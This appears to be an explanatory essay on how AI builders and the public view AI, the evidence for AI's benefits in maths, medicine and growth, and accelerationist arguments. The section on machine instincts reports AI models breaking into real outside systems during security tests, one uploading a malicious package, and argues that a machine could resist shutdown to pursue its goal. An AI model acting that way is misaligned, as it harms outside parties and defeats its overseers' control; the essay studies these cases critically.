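In surveys that compare the two groups, AI researchers at companies trust the industry more than those at universities. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 1,013 authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences for the Pew Research Center between August and October 2024. Among those at universities, 60 per cent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those at private companies. In the UCL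 survey, company researchers were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI, but also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7 per cent compared with 4). "Company" here covers any private employer, including a bank that uses AI to detect fraud.

Interviews include more people from the leading laboratories, but the samples are very small. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, some from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and others from universities. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the laboratory staff that it would lead to explosive growth, and so tended to take both the greatest hopes and the related fears less seriously.

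Laboratories also employ people with very different jobs. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts to rate the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, while academics and engineers both averaged above 3. A survey of a laboratory's safety team could therefore give a very misleading picture of its engineers' views, and vice versa.

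Public profiles are a poor guide to what people building AI believed. Adding "e/acc" to a profile in 2023 required no commitment, and many who did so were investors or onlookers.

Employee letters are better evidence because signing one can annoy an employer. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that 1,134 staff at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed one such letter by 28 July 2026. The signatures show that some staff at these companies don't want unrestricted speed. They don't show what most staff think, because they leave out people who refused to sign and people who never saw the letter. People whose employers support a letter also risk less by signing it.

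Journalists mostly report the views of executives and of employees willing to talk. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) describes several AI company heads who supported a coordinated slowdown and others who disliked the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. Executives make such statements partly for regulators, customers and investors, and their engineers may disagree. Reporters also have reason to look for people with strong opinions, so someone who finds AI useful but has no theory about the course of history is unlikely to appear in a story about accelerationism.

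### How the public differs

McClain and colleagues asked 5,410 American adults many of the same questions in August 2024. Pew weighted the public's answers to represent the whole country. It could not do this for the experts because no complete list of AI experts exists, so the expert results describe only the people who responded.

| View | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
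| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will improve how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |
| More worried about too little regulation than too much | 56% | About 60% |

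AI experts and the public differ greatly over benefits and jobs but hardly at all over misinformation, bias and regulation. Most of these experts were hopeful about AI, but most also worried more about weak rules than strict ones. Investors who oppose regulation, such as Andreessen, therefore disagree with most experts and with the public.

By 2026 most Americans thought AI was moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports that 63 per cent of adults surveyed from 17 to 23 February said "too quickly", 19 per cent "at about the right pace" and 2 per cent "too slowly", while 16 per cent were not sure. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* adds that 40 per cent of the 5,119 respondents expected AI to harm society, 59 per cent did not trust companies to manage it responsibly and 67 per cent did not trust the government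 to regulate it.

In the AI Impacts survey, 38 per cent of researchers wanted faster progress. The questions differ, and AI advanced a great deal between October 2023 and February 2026, so some of those researchers may have changed their minds. Still, wording alone is unlikely to explain a difference as large as that between 38 per cent and 2 per cent.

### Why are the builders more hopeful?

In the AI Impacts survey, 55 per cent of the researchers who answered a question about people's concerns over future AI risks said these came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Ignorance probably explains some of the gap between public and expert opinion. In a 2023 British survey, 36 per cent of the public did not believe that AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of the UCL researchers. That view is hard to defend when doctors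 already use AI to help screen for disease.

But the public agrees with the experts about many of the dangers rather than exaggerating them, which suggests that ignorance isn't the main cause of its doubts. O'Donovan and colleagues found that British adults and AI researchers chose the same three leading harms: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. In the Pew survey, the experts were gloomier than the public about truck drivers' jobs, with 62 per cent expecting AI to leave fewer of them, compared with 33 per cent of the public. Familiarity hasn't removed the public's doubts either. Pew Research Center (2026) found that chatbot use had risen substantially since 2024, yet more adults still expected AI to affect them badly than well. A researcher who knows how a model works may also know little about how employers will use it or who will receive the profits.

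Self-selection is another likely cause. People who think a technology is useful are more likely to spend their careers on it, so some of the optimism probably came before the expertise. But some people join the field to make it safer. Loakman and Lin suggest this as one reason why half of the practitioners in their study could expect harm from AI and keep working on it.

The field also attracts more men than women, and men are more hopeful about AI. In the Pew survey, 63 per cent of male experts and 36 per cent of female experts expected a positive impact on the country. If half the experts had been women, and men and women had answered at the same rates, the overall figure would have been about 50 per cent instead of 56. That is still far above the public's 17 per cent, so the shortage of women explains only a small part of the gap between experts and the public.

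People who build AI also stand to gain from it, which may influence their views. Loakman and Lin found that 31 per cent of practitioners, but only 4 per cent of the public, would let companies train models on copyrighted work without permission, and they note that many AI jobs pay far better than most others. The larger UCL survey gives less support to this explanation. In that survey, 43 per cent of industry researchers and 47 per cent of academic researchers said companies should need the creator's explicit permission to use work as training data, and the difference was not significant. However, academics also benefit from the AI boom through grants, students and job offers, so comparing them with company staff may understate the effect of money.

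People with a financial interest in AI are not necessarily dishonest, or even mistaken. In the Pew figures, experts and the public differ by 52 percentage points on whether AI will benefit them personally, but by 39 points on whether it will benefit the country. An AI engineer who expects to do well and an office worker who expects to lose her job could both be right about themselves, but either would be wrong to assume that everyone else will fare the same way.

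## How far does the evidence support the belief that AI will solve humanity's problems?

By December 2026, AI had solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics and made hurricane forecasts more accurate. It had not cured a major disease or made a visible difference to world poverty or long-run economic growth.

The record is uneven because problems persist for different reasons. Some persist because nobody knows the answer, or because people have plausible answers but must test them slowly on living bodies or physical materials. Others need money, energy or trained staff that are in short supply, or persist because people want things that conflict. Most problems have more than one of these causes. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, and scientists are still looking for better vaccines, but many victims die because they had no bed net or lived far from a clinic.

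### Where knowledge was missing

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because it does not require patients or factories, and a computer can check a finished proof. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents, running on an unreleased model, had settled a question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the agents found that the equations can "blow up", meaning that a quantity such as the fluid's speed grows without limit. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for an answer since 2000. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reports that the work took 88 hours, or about a century of machine time if every agent worked throughout.

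Later results took much less computing. In October OpenAI released 372 results that solved open problems or made substantial progress on them. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all came from one agent answering one prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a service sold to the public.

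On 20 November Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis, which bears on how prime numbers are distributed, had been open for 167 years. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how volunteers confirmed it within a day, using several independent checking programs. According to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026), Alpöge also attempted a version for human readers, which ran past 250,000 pages and which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but do not yet understand why.

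These proofs are the best evidence that AI can find knowledge that people had failed to find, but they help few people directly. Aircraft engineers already solve the Navier–Stokes equations approximately, and their methods work as well as before. Number theorists had long suspected that the Riemann hypothesis was true and had worked out many of its consequences. Developers can also train a model on mathematics by automatically marking its answers right or wrong, but nobody can mark a plan to end homelessness that way.

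Weather forecasting has more obvious practical value. Forecasters have decades of measurements to train a model on, and they can check its predictions against each storm within days. AFP reported that three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's model are on average as accurate as two-day forecasts from older models, which gives people an extra day to prepare (*AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, November 2026). In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, the meteorologist Michael Lowry compared the model with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. He found that the model was up to 30 per cent better at predicting a storm's path five days ahead and about as good at predicting its strength.

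Even a perfect forecast saves lives only if people can act on it. In 2008 India's weather service warned Myanmar about Cyclone Nargis roughly two days before it struck. About 138,000 people died or went missing, because few coastal villages had shelters and the military government did little to warn or evacuate people.

### Where testing is slow

AI company heads make their boldest promises about medicine. Drug developers have to test a new drug by giving it to people and waiting for the results, because a computer cannot check a drug the way it checks a proof.

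Most of the time needed to develop rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, comes after the design stage, where AI was used. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein that the drug attacks and to design the molecule. The company says it took about 18 months to get from a target to a molecule ready for safety studies, a stage that often takes several years. It reached that point in early 2021. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September 2026 that it had treated the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. If so, the whole programme will have taken about a decade.

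According to *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, a phase III trial will compare the drug rentosertib with a placebo in 320 people with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis at 47 Chinese centres. It will measure how quickly patients' lung capacity declines over 52 weeks. Faster computers cannot shorten that period, because the researchers want to know what happens over a year.

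An earlier 12-week study of 71 patients, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, gives good reasons to run the trial. Patients on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost about 20. But only 18 people took the highest dose, and small trials often find large effects that shrink in later studies.

No AI-discovered drug had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest is zasocitinib, with an FDA decision due in early 2027. Whether it counts as AI-discovered is disputed, because Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

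According to the FDA's general figures, which the tracker repeats, about 70 per cent of drugs pass Phase 1, 33 per cent of those pass Phase 2, and 25 to 30 per cent of those that reach Phase 3 pass it. At these rates, about 6 of every 100 drugs that enter human trials pass all three phases.

So far AI has done little to change this. Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, describe a review in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* that calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". AI has become good at finding drug candidates, but in Phase 2 trials they meet the same obstacle as other drugs, proving that they work in large and varied groups of patients. Investors have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, but very few of the resulting medicines have got beyond Phase 2.

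One exception is a Phase 3 trial in which Moderna and Merck use AI to choose targets in each cancer patient's tumour and give the resulting treatment alongside an existing medicine. Primack and Rychlewski note that this is closer to making decisions about individual patients than to discovering new drugs.

Optimists can fairly object that the drugs now in late trials came from the AI of about 2020, which was far weaker than today's. The disappointing results are therefore weak evidence of what current models can design. But because of the same delay, nobody will know how good those designs are until the 2030s. Dogum reports in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* that Isomorphic Labs, the drug company Demis Hassabis founded, raised $5 billion in 2026. Dogum expects AI to produce better drugs faster, but is "highly doubtful" that it will cure most diseases within ten years.

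### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Under Amdahl's law, the steps that AI cannot speed up limit how much faster a whole drug programme can become. If discovery and design take up 20 per cent of a ten-year programme and AI does them 100 times faster, the overall speed-up is 1 / (0.8 + 0.2 / 100), or about 1.25, and the programme takes about eight years. Even if AI did that work instantly, the programme would still take eight years. Researchers could save just as much time by leaving discovery and design alone and cutting the other eight years of work to six.

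Optimists reply that AI will take on more than 20 per cent of the work. It could also find suitable patients, run laboratories day and night and control the robots that handle samples. Amdahl's law can be used to estimate how much this would speed up the whole process.

| Share of the programme that AI speeds up | Times faster | Overall speed-up | Length of a ten-year programme |
|---|---|---|---|
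| 20% | 100 | 1.25 | 8.0 years |
| 80% | 2 | 1.67 | 6.0 years |
| 80% | 10 | 3.57 | 2.8 years |
| 95% | 100 | 16.8 | 0.6 years |

Doubling the speed of most of the drug programme saves twice as much time as making discovery 100 times faster. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much AI can shorten trials, and how well it designs molecules matters less.

More effective drugs would allow smaller trials. The number of patients needed to detect an effect falls with the square of the effect's size, so if a drug worked twice as well, researchers could detect the benefit with about a quarter as many people, such as 80 instead of 320. Checking for rare side effects would still require large trials. However well a drug works, researchers must treat about 3,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one person in 1,000.

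Investors disagree about how much AI will help with clinical trials. Bijan Salehizadeh of NaviMed Capital told Primack and Rychlewski that he expects it to handle statistics and paperwork but not the costly work of enrolling and monitoring patients at hundreds of sites. Robert Nelsen of Arch Venture Partners was more hopeful, but he wanted much more data on cells and populations, and regulatory reform.

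Robotic laboratories can make materials quickly but misidentify them. In 2023 the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported making 41 new materials in 17 days. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop examined the results with colleagues and concluded that the lab's software had misidentified the materials and that none of them was new.

Amdahl's law also doesn't account for drugs that fail in trials. If AI raised the share of drugs that pass Phase 2 from 33 to 66 per cent, and the other rates stayed the same, companies would get twice as many medicines from the same number of candidates, even if no trial ran faster. This is probably the strongest reason to expect AI to improve medicine within a decade, and Phase 2 results over the next few years will test it.

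### Health, schooling and income in poor countries

Poor countries often lack doctors and teachers, and AI can supply some of their knowledge cheaply. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, published a study of 39,849 patient visits. Clinicians with an AI assistant made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than colleagues without one. But the study found no significant difference in how many patients later said they felt better, and OpenAI, which helped to run the study, sells the model.

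In Benin City, Nigeria, World Bank researchers studied a six-week after-school programme in which pupils used a chatbot with a teacher's guidance. On the final test, these pupils scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than pupils who did not take part. A gain of that size would move a pupil in the middle of a class of 100 up about 12 places. Since the other pupils had no extra lessons, some of the gain may have come from the extra time with a teacher.

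Results for income are weaker. In a study of 640 small-business owners in Kenya, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some of them an AI adviser and found no effect on average. Owners who were already doing well did better with the advice, while those who were struggling did worse. A more promising and much larger example comes from India, where the government sent AI-based monsoon forecasts to 38 million farmers in 2025. Farmers there lose seed and money if they plant before the rains settle in.

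These programmes look useful, and some of them are cheap enough to spread. But none of the studies shows that AI has reduced poverty across a country. No poor region has so far matched the 20 per cent annual growth that Dario Amodei imagined for the developing world. His forecast was for the years after powerful AI arrives, so the absence of such growth today does not disprove it.

### Forecasts of ability and forecasts of benefit

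AI's abilities have grown faster than most people expected. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress, and only slightly. Todd suggests that anyone who had stretched the leaders' six-month predictions to between six and 18 months would have done well.

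AI's progress in mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054. Todd gave this a 7 per cent chance of happening by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted such progress, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Todd expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September.

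Revenue also grew faster than forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AGI arrives unusually fast, put the largest company's annual revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Overall, though, events had moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in that scenario.

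Some people who followed AI closely judged the speed of its progress quite well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7 per cent. The forecasters were also close on tests of software engineering and AI research, but they underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, by 20 percentage points.

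Todd's scores mostly concern what AI can do and how much customers pay for it. Cautious forecasters have been right so far about the effects that matter most to techno-optimists. Todd and most of these forecasters expected that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP and employment, and he finds that it has not. The industry has forecast AI's abilities well, which is a reason to take its next forecasts of abilities seriously. That record is much weaker evidence for its forecasts of cures and abundance, which depend on hospitals, governments and other organisations that AI companies do not run.

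The investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI and urged him to be more positive. Amodei replied on X in August 2026 that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). He thought the industry could win back trust by actually curing cancer, for example, rather than by advertising.

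Amodei made this statement without withdrawing his promises, and the deadlines he set for them have not passed, though his critics can quote it as an admission of failure. The statement is stronger evidence against the claim that AI is already transforming human welfare.

### How much will AI add to growth?

American economic figures for 2026 show a boom in building AI but no clear evidence of unusually fast productivity growth. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter, and Axios, in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, partly credited business investment in AI. But a data centre adds to GDP while companies are building it, whether or not it proves useful. Output per hour is a better measure of whether AI is making people more productive. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour outside farming had risen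 2.1 per cent in a year, about the average since 1947.

In *How fast is transformative AI approaching?*, Pethokoukis (2026) contrasts two schools of thought. The "Acela Corridor Consensus", named after the train between Washington and Boston, holds that AI is an important but familiar kind of technology. The "San Francisco Consensus" expects superintelligence fairly soon. Pethokoukis works among the first group but thinks it may be too cautious.

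The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist who won a Nobel prize in 2024. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, published that year, estimates that AI could affect about 20 per cent of economic tasks, and that using it would be profitable within ten years in 23 per cent of those, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. Multiplying that share by an average cost saving of 14.4 per cent gives a productivity gain of about 0.66 per cent over the decade.

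Acemoglu's assumption about adoption already looks low. Todd reports that people were using AI to help with 5.7 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025. The two measures are not identical, but this share, reached in about two years, is higher than the one Acemoglu assumed for ten. Even with 5.7 per cent, his calculation gives a gain of only 0.8 per cent. If AI could instead halve the cost of half of all tasks, the gain would be 25 per cent, or a little over 2 per cent a year for a decade. Agents that can do a day's work unaided make such figures easier to imagine than in 2024. Acemoglu also left out the possibility that AI would speed up scientific discovery, which is central to the optimists' case.

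Models of explosive growth, which economists often define as growth of about 30 per cent a year, assume instead that machines will eventually do nearly all work. At present, adding machines without adding workers brings smaller and smaller gains. If machines could replace the workers, owners could reinvest what the machines produce in more machines, which would then build still more.

Suppose that every $3 of machines produces $1 of output a year, that owners reinvest a quarter of output, and that 5 per cent of machines wear out each year. The economy then grows by 0.25 / 3 − 0.05, or about 3.3 per cent a year, which is an ordinary rate. If better technology made each machine four times as productive, growth would rise to 0.25 × 4 / 3 − 0.05, or about 28 per cent. Growth this fast therefore requires much better machines as well as full automation, and supporters of these models expect automated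 research to produce those improvements.

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in 2017 how a few essential tasks could limit the growth that AI brings. American farms, for example, became so productive that they now account for only about 1 per cent of national output, so even a much larger harvest would add little to growth. If AI makes software and legal advice almost free, people will spend more of their income on whatever remains expensive, such as housing or care by another person. Growth will then depend on those things, just as the parts of a computer program that can't be sped up limit its overall speed (Amdahl's law).

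In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on institutions. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products and from making the organisational changes needed to use them. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

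Their view fits the evidence of 2026 best so far, since it allows for AI proving famous theorems while productivity grows at its usual rate. Impressive models do not refute their thesis, which never depended on models being disappointing. The speed at which customers have started paying for AI fits it less well, though the $100 billion they spend a year is still less than a tenth of 1 per cent of world output. AI agents can also rewrite a company's software and train its staff, whereas electric motors could not help anyone redesign a factory. If agents do this well, organisations may change much faster than they did for electricity.

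| Position | Main assumption | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's low estimate | AI changes only a small share of tasks within ten years | Productivity growth stays far above its long-run average for several years |
| Explosive growth models | Machines come to do nearly all work, including research | Machines do most work, but growth stays near its present rate |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Organisations adapt over decades, even when AI improves quickly | Hospitals, schools and factories reorganise around AI within a few years |

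### Can intelligence settle conflicts between people?

Intelligence can solve a distribution problem when a cleverer arrangement leaves everyone better off. For example, a man may want to give his wife a kidney but have the wrong blood type. The economist Alvin Roth and his colleagues designed methods for matching such couples to exchange donors, and hospitals have carried out thousands of transplants that would otherwise have been impossible. AI could probably find many more arrangements of this kind.

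AI is less useful when one person's gain is another's loss. If two heirs want the same house, better lawyers for both will not produce a second house. Much of world poverty is closer to this case. The World Bank estimated in 2025 that 808 million people lived on less than $3 a day, after adjusting for local prices. Giving each of them an extra dollar a day would cost about $295 billion a year, or roughly a quarter of 1 per cent of world output. Although reaching everyone would be difficult and money alone would not build a working state, superintelligence is not needed to see that rich countries could afford the payments.

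Optimists can answer that growth has reduced poverty far more than charity has, as in China, and that people share more willingly when they have more. That is a good reason to want growth, but it does not guarantee that growth from AI would reach the poor. China's growth came largely from employing hundreds of millions of people, and AI may reduce the demand for such workers.

Labour's share of income in the United States is already falling. The International Business Times reported in December 2026, in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, that pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of national income in the third quarter. At that rate, 2026 would be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The long decline began well before anyone used chatbots, so AI cannot be its main cause. Workers can gain even while their share falls. If national income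 doubled and labour's share dropped from 50 to 40 per cent, workers' total income would still rise by 60 per cent, though people who lost their jobs might receive none of it.

*‘We Must Act Now’* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS, describes a July 2026 statement in which more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates urged governments to prepare. They argued that policy could steer AI towards helping workers instead of replacing them, and could spread the gains more widely. One signatory, the economist Anton Korinek, said that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers, while "AI may give us only a few years".

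War is a harder test of this belief. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that because war is destructive, there should usually be a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. They fail to reach one partly because each side hides its strength and has reasons to bluff, and partly because neither can trust the other to keep a promise once the balance of power has changed. AI might help with hidden information by making it easier to check what an enemy is doing, but it could make promises harder to trust. If one country expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage from AI within a few years, it has a reason to act before that happens, even if both governments understand the situation.

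The same difficulty arises within countries. An AI system could design an excellent tax on the profits of automation, but a legislature would still have to pass it. The owners of the most profitable machines would have the most money to spend on stopping it, and they could use AI to help.

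## Why do accelerationists think caution is more dangerous than speed?

Accelerationists argue that if AI brings the benefits its builders expect, every year of delay deprives people of them. They also argue that people exaggerate AI's dangers, and that attempts to slow it would create worse ones. Several of these arguments are good reasons to prefer some safety measures to others, but none shows that going as fast as possible is safest. The argument that people will die because of delay comes closest, but it depends on how much safer a delay would make AI, which nobody has measured.

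### Do machines need instincts to be dangerous?

Marc Andreessen dismisses killer AI as a "category error", partly on evolutionary grounds. AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) quotes his point that AI is not a living being "primed by billions of years of evolution". People want to survive and to outrank one another because ancestors who wanted those things left more descendants, but software has no such ancestry.

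Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, makes a more careful version of this argument. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote in *Scientific American* in 2019 that intelligence does not produce a wish to dominate, and that humans have this wish because they evolved as social animals. LeCun accepts that machines will have goals, but he expects engineers to choose them and to build in limits that the machines cannot override.

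But a machine could seek power without any instinct for it, because having more resources and staying switched on will usually help it achieve its goal, whatever that is. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. It has a reason to resist being switched off because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. LeCun answers that engineers can add an instruction to accept being switched off. They can try, but they train today's models by reward and cannot yet check that a model has learned the limit they intended.

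Several incidents in 2026 tested whether software without instincts stays within the limits people set. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

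LeCun and Andreessen could fairly say that these models showed no ambition. The testers had asked them to hack something, people had made the configuration error, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. The incidents are therefore weak evidence that AI will turn on humanity, but they do show that a system without evolved drives can do serious harm that its makers never intended.

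### Would competition make AI safer than regulation?

Guillaume Verdon expects competition to align AI better than regulators could, because customers abandon products that lie to them or damage their business, and they find out about faults long before an official does. He also thinks that if many companies run different systems, no single fault can ruin everything, and some systems can guard against others. Andreessen's firm likewise introduced the podcast *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023) by saying that the free market should decide AI's future.

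The history of chatbots partly supports this. Researchers began training models on people's ratings of their answers partly for safety, and companies adopted the technique because it made their products more useful. But customers reward only what they notice and like. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered users excessively, after early tests had suggested that people preferred it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, after complaints.

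Competition works worst for disasters that would cost far more than the company responsible could pay. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones values preventing one death at $10 million, a typical American figure. At that price, protecting 340 million Americans from a 1 per cent chance of death would be worth about $34 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year. If the company causing the risk is worth $1 trillion, its shareholders cannot lose more than that, so on financial grounds alone they should pay no more than $10 billion to remove the same risk, or about one 3,400th as much.

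Executives don't want to die either, which gives them another reason to be careful. Still, each of them bears only a tiny share of the total risk and might collect a large share of the profits. Verdon would make companies liable for harm, which should work well for ordinary accidents but would not work for a catastrophe that bankrupted the company or closed the courts.

Jones also estimates how much a country should spend on reducing the risk. He deliberately uses low figures: a 1 per cent chance of extinction, safety spending so ineffective that 1 per cent more reduces the risk by only a hundredth of 1 per cent, and a life valued at 180 years of consumption. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 by 180 gives 0.018, so the country should spend about 1.8 per cent of a year's income. Jones thinks spending $100 billion in the United States would be easy to justify, and asks whether the government should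 tax AI chips to pay for it.

### Can fear of AI make itself come true?

Nick Land and his colleagues at Warwick used the word "hyperstition" for a fiction that helps make itself real. Verdon applies the idea to AI, arguing that people who keep predicting disaster make it more likely. There is some truth in this. OpenAI and Anthropic were both founded out of fear that someone less careful would build AGI first, and both added to the race their founders feared.

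Predictions of disaster can also affect AI models, because developers train them on text that includes many stories about machines turning on people. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of documents. More text about misaligned AI made the models behave worse. Adding text about well-behaved AI cut the rate of misaligned answers from 45 to 9 per cent.

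This experiment is the best evidence for Verdon's view, but it doesn't mean people should stop discussing the danger. Developers can filter the stories out or add better ones, and they would have no reason to do either if nobody had warned them. People also sometimes prevent a harm because they were warned about it. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to phase the gases out. Verdon might answer that the chemists had identified a specific cause with a practical remedy, whereas talk of AI doom often offers neither, but that is a good reason to prefer specific warnings.

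### Is central control the greater danger?

To stop everyone from building powerful AI, an authority would have to watch every large data centre, and eventually perhaps much smaller collections of chips. Accelerationists fear that whoever held such power would keep it. The philosopher Toby Ord, who takes the risk of extinction from AI seriously, also fears what he calls a "world in chains", a global dictatorship so good at surveillance and indoctrination that nobody could ever overthrow it. He regards this as almost as bad as extinction, because either would permanently end humanity's prospects.

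Badly designed limits could increase this danger. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a pause with an exemption for national security would move AI work from civilian companies to the military. The public would know less about the work, and a leader planning a coup might find the AI easier to use.

However, leaving AI unregulated does not keep power dispersed. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and if one of them reached superintelligence well before the others, it could become as powerful as the government that accelerationists fear. Rules can also be narrow. For example, regulators could inspect a few dozen enormous data centres without monitoring the people who use chatbots.

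Dispersing power is also dangerous, which Jones illustrates with nuclear weapons. The world has managed to live with them because very few people control one. If a billion people had an AI that could help design a deadly virus, and only one in ten million wanted to use it that way, a hundred people would be trying. Accelerationists answer that everyone else could defend themselves with AI. That may work against hackers, since a company can repair its software in hours. It would help less against a virus that spreads around the world before anyone can manufacture a vaccine. The fear of central control is a strong reason to give any regulator limited powers, an expiry date and courts that can overrule it.

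### Is the technology inevitable?

Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who founded the startup Mechanize, argue that people cannot choose whether to automate work, only whether to do it now or wait for others to. All three came from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Fortune reported that the head of the campaign group PauseAI US called Besiroglu a traitor when he announced the company in 2025. Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* reports that Mechanize will consider itself successful once AI can do nearly everything a person does at a computer. Barnett told an interviewer that the benefit of a much wealthier society would outweigh the harm to people who lost their jobs.

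*The Future of AI is Already Written* (2025) argues that technological development is inevitable. History offers good evidence for part of this argument. Peoples in the Americas and Eurasia had no contact for thousands of years, yet both developed farming, cities and writing. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. If an invention is feasible and valuable, someone will probably make it, so one inventor's refusal changes little.

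*AI acceleration*, from Faster, please!, quotes the British physicist James Chadwick's recollection of realising in the spring of 1941 that a nuclear bomb was "not only possible — it was inevitable". Chadwick was right that some country would build one, but the number of countries that would have one was not inevitable. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them in 2026, because alliances, treaties and export controls kept the number down.

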